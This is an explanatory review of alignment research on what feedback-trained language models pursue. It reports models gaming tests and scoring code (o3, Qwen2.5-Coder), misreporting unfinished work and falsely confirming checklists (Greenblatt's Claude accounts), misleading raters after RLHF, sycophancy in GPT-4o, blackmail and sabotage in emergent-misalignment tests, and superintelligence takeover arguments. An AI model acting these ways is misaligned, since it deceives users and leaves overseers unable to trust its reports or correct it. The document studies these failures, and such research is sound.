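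[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. Without the second term, the probe could answer 50% to everything with zero loss. With it, that answer gives a loss of 0.25, whereas 90% and 10% give a loss of only 0.01. Minimizing the loss doesn't determine which answers are true, so someone still has to work out whether a high output means "true" or "false".

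Across six models and ten sets of questions, the method was about 4 percentage points more accurate than asking the models directly. It also stayed accurate when the prompt encouraged wrong answers. This was the first good sign that people could read a model's knowledge separately from its output.

Farquhar, Varma, Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023) that a probe can minimize the loss without detecting truth. For example, a probe could output p(yes) = 1 and p(no) = 0 for every question that mentions an animal, and the reverse for every other question. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always zero, so the loss is zero, even though the outputs don't depend on which answer is correct. The same is true for any other yes-or-no property of the question.

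A simple probe can't compute every such property, so Farquhar and colleagues checked what happens in practice. They added the word "banana" or "shed" at random to film reviews, and the probe often learned which word was there instead of whether the review was positive. When they added the opinion of a fictional person, Alice, the probe often learned her opinion instead. They concluded that the method finds whatever feature is most prominent. They expected later methods that don't use labels to have the same trouble telling a model's knowledge from a simulated character's.

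The Alice experiment illustrates the worry about human simulators on a small scale. Probes trained on correct labels could still recover from the model's activations whether the review was positive. The difficulty was identifying the right feature without labels.

### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

People can often label easy questions correctly. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues tested whether those labels are enough to elicit what a model knows. They fine-tuned models on 12 datasets, including arithmetic and general knowledge, to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" appeared. Bob represents a mistaken judge whose beliefs the model has learned to repeat.

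They trained probes on activations from Alice's questions and tested them on Bob's. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random true answer above a random false one, which is 50% for guessing and 100% for a perfect probe. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between the models' performance in truthful and untruthful contexts. For example, if a model scored 95% for Alice and 45% for Bob, a probe that recovered 89% of the gap would score about 90% on Bob's questions. When the test questions were harder than the training questions, the best method still recovered 75% of the gap.

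Probes worked especially well in the middle layers, which suggests that the models computed the correct answer before giving Bob's. These results are direct evidence that a network can represent the truth and a judge's belief separately, and that labels on easy cases can help people find the truth on harder ones.

The setting was favourable, though. The models had to keep answering Alice correctly, so training encouraged them to keep track of the truth. Ordinary feedback training may include no prompts that require the correct answer in cases that every rater gets wrong. Bob's errors were also simple and artificial, and the probe's training labels were correct.

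### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Probes read the information inside a model, but developers would also like the model to use that information when its training labels are wrong. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a model would do this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). Because no model was superhuman at the tasks they cared about, they used a small model in place of the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those labels, mistakes included.

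Their measure was the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovered:

gap recovered = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would recover none.

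| Task | Gap recovered by ordinary training | With an extra method |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | About half, when a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4 | Nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the weakest supervisors, above 40% with much stronger ones | Higher, using a chain of models of increasing size |
| Reward modelling for ChatGPT | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Somewhat higher, after further training on the text of the answers |

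For the language benchmarks, the extra method added a term to the loss:

(1 − α) × (disagreement with the supervisor) + α × (disagreement with the student's own firm answer)

The second part encourages the student to keep its own confident answers when they differ from the supervisor's. The number α sets how much weight this part gets. The second part helps if the student's initial answer is right, but it would also strengthen confident mistakes.

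These results support the idea that a strong model can infer the task from poor labels and then do it more accurately than the labels. Wentworth hoped this would happen with human values. But the weakest result was on reward modelling, the task closest to the dispute. The "correct" labels for that task were themselves human preferences, so a student that recovered the whole gap would only have learned to predict ratings well. The experiment didn't test whether the student would learn what the raters wanted when their ratings were mistaken.

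The OpenAI team also saw students become less accurate with more training, because they began to learn the supervisor's errors. The team warned that this could be much worse with human supervisors, because GPT-4 may find a small model's mistakes hard to predict, but a superhuman model could probably imitate human mistakes easily.

Researchers have since tried the approach on vision models, reasoning and trustworthiness. Some of the studies listed in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) examine whether it still works when the data contain misleading correlations. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses mathematically how weak supervision draws out features the strong model already has. On that account, a weak supervisor's labels help most when the strong model has already learned the relevant feature.

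### Labels from the model itself

Developers might also do without the supervisor. Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a model choose its own training labels by looking for a set that fits together. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, searches for the labels with the highest value of

α × (how well the labels predict one another) − (number of contradictions)

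For the first part, the model predicts each label from all the other labelled examples, and the method adds up the log probabilities it gives. Labelling everything "true" would score well on this part because such labels are very easy to predict. The second part penalises that by counting contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both being marked correct.

A version for larger datasets replaces this search with repeated training. The model labels everything and removes the contradictions. The method then divides the data into parts. For each part, it trains a copy of the model on the other parts and uses that copy to relabel the part left out. The new labels become the training data for the next round.

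Models trained on these labels did as well as models trained on the benchmarks' correct labels, and better than models trained on ordinary crowdworkers' labels, at checking mathematical solutions, spotting common misconceptions and judging which of two chatbot answers was better. The method reached about 80% accuracy at guessing an author's gender from blog posts, compared with an estimated 60% for people. Wen and colleagues also trained a reward model without human labels and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which beat a version trained with human supervision.

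The success with reward models is encouraging after OpenAI's poor result, but the method can find only concepts that are already prominent in the model. When the team invented a user who preferred poems that mention the sun, the method did no better than chance, because nothing in the model made that preference stand out from other possible ones. The original method also works poorly on long texts, since many examples have to fit into the model's input at once.

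The benchmarks also don't show whether the method finds truth or expert opinion. Informed people have written down the correct answers to questions about common misconceptions many times. If a model labelled each answer according to what a well-read person would believe, its labels would be coherent and it would get an excellent score.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains why such methods can match training on correct labels. Coherent labels are those with the shortest description, given what the model learned from its original training data. On this account, the process is only partly unsupervised, because people wrote much of that data. The theory also implies that the outcome depends, as in Christiano's vault, on whether what is true or what people believe is simpler to describe. Coherence may therefore favour our mistakes even if nobody supplies a mistaken label.

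## 2024 to 2026: tests of what feedback-trained models pursue

A model trained on feedback could end up pursuing the intended concept, its raters' approval, or some internal quantity that matches no human concept. Researchers can compare these three possibilities by observing what models do when real success and a high score require different actions.

### Raters with three minutes or ten

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's wrong answers harder for people to spot. It used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, a model wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of a benchmark's tests for that problem,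 34 on average. Both models were small, with about 7 billion parameters.

The team then trained the models on rewards that imitated human judgement. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. The team had too little data on people's judgements of programs to do the same for the programming task. In a pilot study, people had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own, so the team rewarded programs that passed the benchmark's two simplest tests.

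People judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer. For the programming task, 10 students who knew the language had ten minutes per program and could run it on tests they wrote. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
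|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

These figures cover only the questions the model got wrong both times. Across all questions, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the answers after training, although the models had barely become more accurate. The students put no less effort into checking programs from the trained model, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests.

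After training, the reading model supported wrong answers with invented statistics and carefully chosen quotations, and it contradicted itself less often. The programming model wrote tangled code that the students found hard to follow, so they had to rely on their own tests. One of its programs passed every test the student wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem was also wrong, but it passed 58% of the benchmark's tests.

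This is weaker evidence than it first appears for the second candidate goal, getting the raters' approval, because neither model dealt with a human rater during reinforcement learning. The programming model earned its reward from two simple tests, so it could do well without any concept of what a student would believe. Learning to pass simple tests was enough to fool people who also relied on simple tests.

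Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, attribute much of the effect to bugs. During training, the reading model received only the first 482 tokens of each passage, which usually didn't contain the answer, so it often had to guess. The reward models received none of the passage, so they could judge only how convincing the reading model's argument sounded, much like the rater in the CUDA example who sees an empty log.

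When the critics supplied the full passages in the Chatbot Arena version, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. They had also switched to a newer model and asked it to reason before answering. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower but didn't fall during training, so the cuts alone may not explain the original result. They didn't repeat the part with human judges or retrain the programming model, though they found that about 30% of the programming problems were also missing text.

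Wen's team replied that developers often cut long texts in training, and that the team had withheld the passages from the reward models to imitate people with no time to read them. Even if the critics are right, the experiment shows that when a reward can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, a model can still earn more of it by becoming more persuasive. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens when the judges have the information they need.

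It is also unclear whether the models internally represented their answers as wrong. Wen and colleagues adapted a probe that had detected flawed programs in a model deliberately trained to write them. The original probe scored 99.3%, where 50% is chance, but the adapted one did little better than chance on the feedback-trained model. The probe may have measured the wrong thing, or the small model may have been unable to detect the faults in its programs.

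### The update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, and began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Sycophancy is the usual name for this tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

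OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

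OpenAI's checks before release had the same weakness. The update did well on the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reactions. Users' approval had already helped train the model, so using it again to judge the model was unlikely to reveal a fault that users enjoyed.

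In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better proxy, since people may come to regret advice that pleased them at the time, but a user can still be satisfied with a false belief for years.

Of the three candidates, the behaviour looks most like a pursuit of approval. But OpenAI had changed several things at once and didn't publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings. It also said that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made the flattery worse. Even if the ratings were the main cause, the model may have learned a habit of agreeing without aiming to be liked, as Turner's account of reward would suggest. The two would look much the same in ordinary conversation. If the model had found some other way to win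 a thumbs-up, that would suggest an aim, but nobody reported this.

### Cheating that a model can recognise

Sometimes a model can describe its own behaviour as different from what the user wants. METR, an organisation that tests how well AI systems work on their own, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), which mainly describes OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Software scored o3's results on programming and AI research tasks. Sometimes o3 raised its score without doing the work, for instance by interfering with the scoring software or copying an answer the software had already calculated.

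METR found such cheating in 39 of 128 runs on one set of research tasks, including all 21 runs of one task, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs on a larger set of tasks. In the research tasks, o3 could read the entire scoring program, which may have prompted o3 to cheat and made cheating easier. The research tasks were also harder.

The evaluators asked o3 ten times whether one of its cheating plans fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it consistently said that its conduct was fine. Earlier systems that exploited the way they were scored couldn't have answered such a question. One well-known program learned to play a boat-racing game by going round in circles to collect bonus points. It had no general knowledge of boats or races and no way to represent what its designers had intended.

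Telling o3 what METR wanted made little difference to how often it planned to cheat. METR ran o3 on one research task 20 times with each of several instructions and counted how often its first response included such a plan.

| Addition to the instructions | Runs with a plan to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 16 of 20 |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 19 of 20 |
| Do not cheat | 16 of 20 |
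| Do not reward hack | 14 of 20 |
| The code will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 14 of 20 |

Twenty runs are too few to rank these instructions, because 16 cheating plans in 20 runs is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 58% to 92%. But misunderstanding the request is a poor explanation for the cheating, since most of it remained under a plain instruction. METR knew of only one person who had cheated in a similar way on its tasks, although people could earn money for high scores.

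This is the clearest small-scale case so far of Bensinger's genie that knows but doesn't care, and it counts against the idea that o3 had fully adopted the intended goal on these tasks. But o3 answered questions about the plan afterwards, and a model can recognise cheating when asked without having considered whether it was cheating while it worked. Some evidence suggests that o3 did think about cheating during the tasks. OpenAI ran a classifier over o3's private reasoning from a sample of METR's requests, and in the flagged cases that the evaluators read, o3 had reasoned about its exploits much as it described them in its output.

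A model might also treat such a test as a puzzle where finding loopholes is part of the challenge. The instruction about Alzheimer's research makes that less likely, though o3 may have recognized that the story was contrived.

High scores in these tests also do not show that o3 wanted reward, since it was no longer in training and received none. METR infers that cheating had earned reward in similar training environments and that the behaviour carried over. In one task, o3 often looked for leaked answers although there were none. That could be a failed attempt to get a high score or a habit left over from training. Both explanations fit Turner's patchwork of motives about as well as they fit a single desire for high scores.

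METR warns that using another model to monitor for cheating, and penalizing what it catches, also rewards cheating that the monitor misses. It cites OpenAI research in which models trained this way sometimes learned to cheat less visibly. The training then favours avoiding detection over not cheating, as Byrnes feared would happen with honesty. METR suggests using the monitor to find flaws in the scoring software and then fixing them, which removes the reward for that exploit without teaching the model to hide it.

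### How a model learns what the tests accept

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained seven open models and tracked them during training to see whether a model learns to recognise the gap between the score and the task before it starts to exploit that gap. Tests on a finished model can't show which came first. The paper studies one model most closely, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder.

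The training set contained about 3,200 programming problems. The reward for a program was the share of tests it passed. This set of tests was incomplete and had three weaknesses that let a program pass without solving the problem. A complete set of tests measured true success but didn't affect the reward. The model saw the problems but not the tests, so it had to find the weaknesses by trial and error.

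The share of reward tests passed rose to 0.86. The true score rose to a peak of 0.49 around step 100, then fell to 0.12, much like the over-optimisation curves of 2022. By the end, about 65% of the model's programs were cheats, meaning they passed at least 80% of the reward tests but less than 10% of the complete ones.

At each stage the researchers also showed the model the same set of programs and asked whether each one solved the problem, whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and whether there was a specific way it could pass those tests without solving the problem. Two other AI models scored the answers from 0 to 5, and in a sample their verdicts agreed with human ones 92% of the time. The researchers also looked for directions in the activations that were associated with high-scoring answers.

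| Ability | First clear in the model's answers | First clear in its activations |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing whether a program solves the problem | Step 27 | Step 22 |
| Predicting whether the tests will accept it | Step 47 | Step 43 |
| Explaining how it could pass without solving the problem | Step 103 | Step 96 |

Sustained cheating began only around step 164. The three abilities together also predicted it. Among versions of the model that cheated less than 5% of the time, those that showed all three abilities on many of the fixed cheats were cheating 37% of the time 20 steps later, compared with 5% for those that showed them on few.

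The score for the first ability measures how clear and specific an assessment is, but the scoring guide doesn't require it to be right. At step 40, the model's reasoning defended the cheating programs as correct 82% of the time and acknowledged that they failed 11% of the time. By step 200, it defended them 14% of the time and acknowledged failure 74% of the time. The model therefore learned to distinguish real success from success on the tests over the same period in which it learned to cheat, rather than starting with a reliable grasp of which cheats were wrong and disregarding it.

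Earlier, the network had probably represented many features of correct programs without applying them properly to these strange ones. The order in the table therefore supports only a narrower claim than the labels suggest, that the model learned to discuss correctness, then the tests, then the weaknesses, and could discuss all three before it cheated often.

### What happened when the reward changed

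At about step 180, when the model was cheating in 40% of cases, Beigi and colleagues made several copies and continued training each with a different reward. For three copies, they repaired two of the reward's three weaknesses, leaving a different one in each. Each copy shifted to the remaining weakness, which accounted for 85–91% of its cheating. Its ability to explain that weakness improved 12 to 17 steps before its behaviour changed.

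Another copy received the true score as its reward. Within 20 steps its cheating fell from 40% to 6%, and later to 3%, but its answers to the three questions hardly changed. When the researchers brought back the flawed reward after 80 steps, cheating returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 in the original run. Training on the true score had reduced the cheating but left the model's knowledge of how to cheat in place.

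They also tested whether the directions in the activations affected behaviour. For each ability they calculated

v = (average activation when the answer scores high) − (average activation when it scores low)

and then removed some of that direction from the model's activations while it worked:

h′ = h − α × [(h · v) / |v|²] × v

h is the original activation, h′ is the altered one, and α sets how much of the component along v to remove, with α = 1 removing all of it. Removing all three directions cut the rate of cheating by 26 percentage points, more than removing random directions did. Accuracy on a separate measure of programming ability that involved no reward tests fell only from 61% to 59%.

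The intervention also reduced the number of partly correct programs that passed the reward tests, and more programs failed outright. So the directions seem to help the model pass the tests, honestly or not, rather than control dishonesty specifically.

If we treat the tests as the raters, this is better evidence for the second candidate goal than anything in the human studies. The model could describe both real success and what the tests would accept, and its behaviour increasingly matched what the tests would accept. It changed course quickly when rewarded by the true score, which suggests that it hadn't acquired a lasting goal of passing one flawed set of tests. It may have been pursuing reward of any kind. Or it may have had no stable goal, with each round of training strengthening whichever habits had just been rewarded. The researchers never told the copies about the new rewards, so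 both explanations predict that behaviour would change only as training changed the network.

The questions mentioned a limited set of tests and a possible mismatch, which may have drawn out ideas the model wouldn't have produced unprompted. Practice at cheating may also make a model better at explaining it, though that can't account for explanations that came before frequent cheating. Beigi and colleagues present the three abilities as one contributor to cheating.

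Automatic tests also differ from human raters, who may become suspicious, look inside the program or change their minds. A test gives the same program the same verdict every time, and its flaws are precise. Wang and colleagues point out that reward models that summarise human preferences tend to reward features such as an authoritative tone. Human weaknesses might be harder for a model to learn than a fixed flaw in a test, or they might be easier, because its original training text already contains a great deal about how to impress people.

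In this setting, a version with 1.5 billion parameters ended up cheating only 8% of the time and showed little sign of the three abilities, whereas a 7-billion-parameter version cheated 48% of the time. In three model families of about that larger size, versions already trained to follow instructions or please raters described the gap better than the base versions. That training didn't necessarily make them cheat more. One version of Llama 3 did best on the three questions but cheated less than the other instruction-trained models.

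### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in November 2025 that models which had learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals, and pretend to be aligned. Researchers call this kind of spread from a narrow lesson to broad misconduct "emergent misalignment". It suggests that the models learned more than how to satisfy a flawed test, because otherwise they should have behaved normally elsewhere.

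MacDiarmid's team found that the most reliable prevention was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still learned to cheat, but the misconduct didn't spread to other behavior. Jose and Stastny (2026) describe those results in *Shallow Beliefs* and repeat the experiment with Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters.

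The training used 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so an honest solution would usually fail, and the instructions hinted at ways to cheat. The trained models then went through three tests. In the first, an AI auditor held conversations that might draw out bad behaviour. In the second, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would detect misalignment. In the third, it could falsely accuse a colleague to win a larger role for itself.

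Models that learned to cheat did worse on these tests than models that didn't, but models that had permission to cheat scored about as well as those that had never learned to cheat. In another replication, which Jose and Stastny also cite, Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from permission on the models they tested. The protection may therefore depend on the model or the details of training.

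None of the three candidate goals explains this neatly. Blackmail doesn't help a program pass its tests, and a desire for ratings gives no obvious reason to commit blackmail in a story that no rater will reward. A plausible explanation is that the model already associates cheating with being a dishonest or malicious agent. Training it to cheat then strengthens that whole character, unless the instructions give an innocent reason for the cheating. Human concepts would then be shaping what the model learns, but one of them would be producing behavior the developers didn't intend.

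Jose and Stastny tried to change the association in advance by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as a useful way for developers to find and fix faults in their tests. By ordinary measures this worked, as the model spoke favourably of cheating, defended this view in debates and approved of its own cheating programs. But once it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than a model that had never read the documents.

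This model's separate training runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a scale where higher is worse, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for ordinary cheating models. Permission in the training instructions still usually prevented the spread, although one wording worked unreliably on this model. So a model's stated opinion of cheating was a poor guide to how learning to cheat would change it.

Other documents did teach models new associations. When documents linked cheating with particular ethical positions, models that later learned to cheat adopted those positions. Jose and Stastny suggest that creating a new association is easier than overriding one the model already has. The documents that failed may even have strengthened the old link by mentioning cheating and misalignment together.

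The tests in this experiment were artificial, and AI models judged much of the behaviour. A model might act harmfully in an obviously staged scenario without pursuing harmful aims in real work. But a habit of exploiting program tests would not by itself explain why the effects appeared across several unrelated scenarios, or why permission to cheat removed them.

### Work that is hard to check

The experiments on cheating mostly involved programs that a computer could score. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a group that studies the risks of misaligned AI, described what he had seen on harder work. He had mainly used Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often leaving them to work alone for long periods on large research and programming projects.

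He found that the models often overstated what they had achieved, left out problems and declared unfinished work complete. They tended to skip parts that were difficult or hard to check. When he asked directly whether they had followed all the instructions, they usually admitted at once that they hadn't.

In one case he asked Opus 4.5 to change how a program handled several tasks at once. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program running on the old ones. The existing tests still passed because they tested the old code. In its report, the model described this as keeping the old versions for compatibility. In another case, a model ran a script to set up new computers, got error messages showing that the script had failed, and reported that the job was done.

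Greenblatt gave models a checklist to stop them from finishing early. To end a session, they had to write a sentence confirming that they had completed the checklist, and they sometimes wrote it when they hadn't. A second AI model that reviewed the work usually described it more accurately, but persuasive reports sometimes misled the reviewer. It did better when he told it exactly what kind of cheating to look for.

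He calls the pattern apparent-success-seeking. Of the candidate goals, it most resembles getting a favourable judgement, and he suspects the main cause is training on hard-to-check tasks with poor grading. If a grader notices a broken section but not a missing one, training rewards the model for leaving out the difficult section. The empty-log example from 2024 predicted much the same behaviour.

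Greenblatt suspects the models are driven by a jumble of motives and rules of thumb that did well in training, together with something like motivated reasoning, rather than by a coherent secret plan. He hadn't seen Anthropic's models tell a clear and obviously deliberate lie in their reports, though he considered the false checklist confirmations lies in effect. He thinks the tendency would eventually be catastrophic if nobody fixed it, but that is a claim about more capable systems, and these observations can't establish it.

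Some of the failures could come from limited ability. A model may not notice that it has solved an easier problem than the one it was given, or may judge the quality of research badly. Opus 4.5 often stopped shortly before it ran out of room for more text, so it may have learned to finish early to avoid being cut off. That would explain the haste better than it would explain the misleading report. Greenblatt says his way of working probably makes these problems more common, and that people who closely supervise models on ordinary programming should see fewer of them. His account is one experienced user's interpretation and includes no controlled comparison.

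He gave a 70% chance that, in the year to April 2027, this behaviour would be greatly reduced or at least no longer be among the main obstacles to using the models, and a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. Both forecasts are for tasks about as hard for future models as his tasks were for Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

He was much less hopeful about conceptual work where experts often disagree and no program can check the answer. He thought similar behaviour would very likely persist there, because judging the work may be almost as hard as doing it.

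## 2025 to 2026: whether an imperfect goal is good enough

Greenblatt's models understood his instructions and cut corners anyway, but the damage was small and he could usually find it. Few people now doubt that language models have some version of our concepts of help, harm and honesty. Since 2025 people have mostly disagreed about how closely an AI's goals must match those concepts once it is far more capable than people.

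### The case for near-certain failure

Yudkowsky and Soares gave the most pessimistic answer in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which came out in September 2025. They argue that people will by default lose control of any superhuman AI they build, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), reconstructs the central argument roughly like this:

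- Current techniques produce AIs with a complex tangle of strange motives that happened to earn high reward in training.
- The world that such an AI would most like is one that people would find basically worthless.
- A superintelligent AI could get the world it would most like, because it could take over and reshape everything.
- So if people build superintelligent AI with current techniques, the result will be a world they would find basically worthless.

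Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the first premise in *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was…*, part of the book's online supplement. An AI trained to paint your barn red might come to like smooth arm movements, bright colours or your approving looks, and would most likely come to like a mixture of many such things. Any of these preferences would get the barn painted, but they would lead to very different behaviour in a much smarter AI that could choose its own surroundings.

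Their main real-world example is evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes. When sperm and egg banks gave people the chance to have hundreds of children, hardly anyone rushed to donate. In an informal online poll, Yudkowsky and Soares asked whether people would pay $1 for a million children to be born with one of their chromosomes, the genetic equivalent of having tens of thousands of children. Nearly half of more than 1,500 respondents said no. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against taking the poll too seriously, since the hypothetical offer came from "a shady superbeing" and the respondents weren't representative.

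On the second premise, Yudkowsky and Soares consider an AI that cares slightly about "free people getting what they want", as one preference among millions. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* lists ways this could go badly. The AI might grant every wish until somebody wishes for the end of humanity. It might move human minds into a simulation where the first person to master the controls rules forever. Or it might count nearly all living things as people and build a paradise for nematode worms. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, and they doubt that an AI would care about people even this much.

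They also concede there that nobody would have to list every human value, because an AI could in principle have the goal of doing what people mean. The task would then be no harder than pointing the AI at humanity and at what humans are trying to do. They think current training is much too coarse for that, and that it matters more for the AI to let people correct it when they find they gave it the wrong goal.

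In *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier…*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that training on human data makes this kind of pointing easier, but say "this doesn't help much." They give the example of a million monkeys at typewriters, who are astronomically more likely to produce the first act of *Hamlet*, if someone corrects their typos, than the complete works of Shakespeare, but still won't produce it. The comparison shows that a huge improvement can be too small to matter, but they assume the odds were tiny to begin with, which the optimists dispute.

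### The case that alignment is already happening

In November 2025 Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked at the research groups FAR.AI and Redwood Research, argued that AIs were basically already trying to do what their developers intend, which is called intent alignment. A month later he quit his job in AI safety because he saw "no point" in more speculative work on alignment, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*.

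Garriga-Alonso observed that as developers kept adding reinforcement learning, models kept getting better at following their developers' intentions. This was the opposite of the classic worry that training hard on a proxy would give AIs goals that people don't share. He acknowledged that models sometimes cheat on their tasks, but it happened much less than he had expected, and he thought each release improved on the last.

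Garriga-Alonso also reinterpreted some of the evidence for dishonesty. In one well-known test, a model acting as a stock trader was told that the company was counting on it, made an illegal trade on inside information and then covered it up. He thinks the model inferred that its managers wanted the trade but preferred not to say so. The rate of such behaviour fell to nearly 0% when researchers strongly discouraged it in the model's instructions, and rose to nearly 100% when they strongly encouraged it. In another experiment, researchers used a lie-detecting probe to set the reward, and the model's rate of lying fell from 25% to 5%. He was surprised that the model hadn't learned to fool the probe instead.

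For future systems, he relies on a chain of supervision. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, an aligned model can help people align its successor, which can then help align the next. He admits the real process might be unstable.

Commenters offered counterexamples. One had asked ChatGPT for quotations from a long PDF and received invented ones, then more invented ones after insisting on real quotations. When Garriga-Alonso tried the same file, the model gave him a real quotation that it had found elsewhere, without mentioning that it couldn't read the document. He called this mainly a reliability problem, though it changed his view slightly. Another commenter cited Anthropic's tests, in which Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on impossible programming tasks 35% of the time even when told to report the problem and not to hard-code answers.

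Garriga-Alonso also argued that models' private reasoning contains no plans to take over the world, although their training data discusses why an AI might want to. Several people replied that we would expect this of any system too weak to succeed, because making such plans would be a waste of time.

Objecting to Garriga-Alonso's argument, a commenter distinguished two kinds of AI. One has a gibberish goal hidden behind good habits, while the other wants people to have good lives but has subtly different ideas of "people" and "good lives". The commenter thought that models' reasoning was strong evidence against the first possibility but not the second, and that a superintelligence of the second kind would probably still kill everyone. Garriga-Alonso agreed that giving a superintelligence today's models' understanding of morality would be fatal, but he expected models to refine that understanding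 as they improved. When asked why an AI whose goal already differed from ours would want it moved closer, he accepted that his argument should be about AIs that let people correct them. The book also favors such AIs, but it disagrees with him about whether current methods can produce them.

Jérémy Andréoletti argued in *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* (2026) that when safeguards fail on unusual inputs, it shows that models haven't adopted the intended rule. Commenters replied that such failures may instead show gullibility or a change of persona.

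### Good behaviour on the inputs that matter

Carlsmith is less optimistic than Garriga-Alonso but doesn't accept the book's argument. He first replies that training an AI differs from evolution. Natural selection couldn't make our ancestors want genetic fitness, because nobody had the concept until recently. The people in the chromosome poll could understand it, but their drives had been in place long before. A language model learns what "helpful" and "honest" mean before developers start shaping its motives. It could understand these concepts without caring about them, but having them so early makes them more likely to become part of what it wants. Developers can also put a model in new situations, see what it does and train it again, whereas evolution never tested how people would behave once they had contraceptives.

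He also thinks that anyone who counts a model's bad behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard should count good behaviour as evidence that it is easy. When models have deceived people or resisted shutdown, they have mostly done so for reasons people can understand, such as finishing a task or playing a character. He had not yet seen a worrying case where a model did so for a truly alien goal, though he thought that could change fast.

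Even so, Carlsmith finds it plausible that AIs' motives will be strange, and his main reply assumes that they are. He accepts that pursuing a slightly wrong long-term goal as hard as possible would produce a worthless world, but he takes this as a reason not to build an AI that pursues any such goal without limit. Yudkowsky uses the term "sovereign" for an AI with values so good that people could let it run the future without being able to stop it. Carlsmith points out that even a sovereign with perfect values would take over. He would rather have AIs that follow instructions and will not seize power, resist shutdown or prevent people from changing the AIs' values.

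This kind of refusal applies to actions. An honest person would refuse to lie now even if that meant she would tell five lies later, because she isn't trying to minimise the number of lies in the world, or even in her own lifetime. Similarly, an AI could check whether each possible action follows the instructions, and reject it if it doesn't. If the AI's idea of honesty differs a little from ours, it will reject a slightly different set of actions, which may do little harm, but the same difference could be disastrous in an AI trying to fill the universe with honesty.

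Carlsmith compares this with image classifiers. Researchers can make pictures that fool a classifier but wouldn't fool any person, so it doesn't process images quite as we do. It can still be reliable enough for ordinary use, including on pictures unlike those in its training. In his view, an AI with strange motives needs to behave safely only on the inputs it actually receives that give it a chance to go rogue.

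Carlsmith uses the same reasoning against the book's account of ambition. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with many motives will probably have at least one that nothing can fully satisfy, so it will always want more resources. Carlsmith answers that such a motive gives the AI some reason to take over, but perhaps not enough. The AI might be content with its other options, fear the consequences of failing, or object to the steps involved. The book's argument works if taking over has almost no downside for the AI, and developers can try to make sure this isn't the case.

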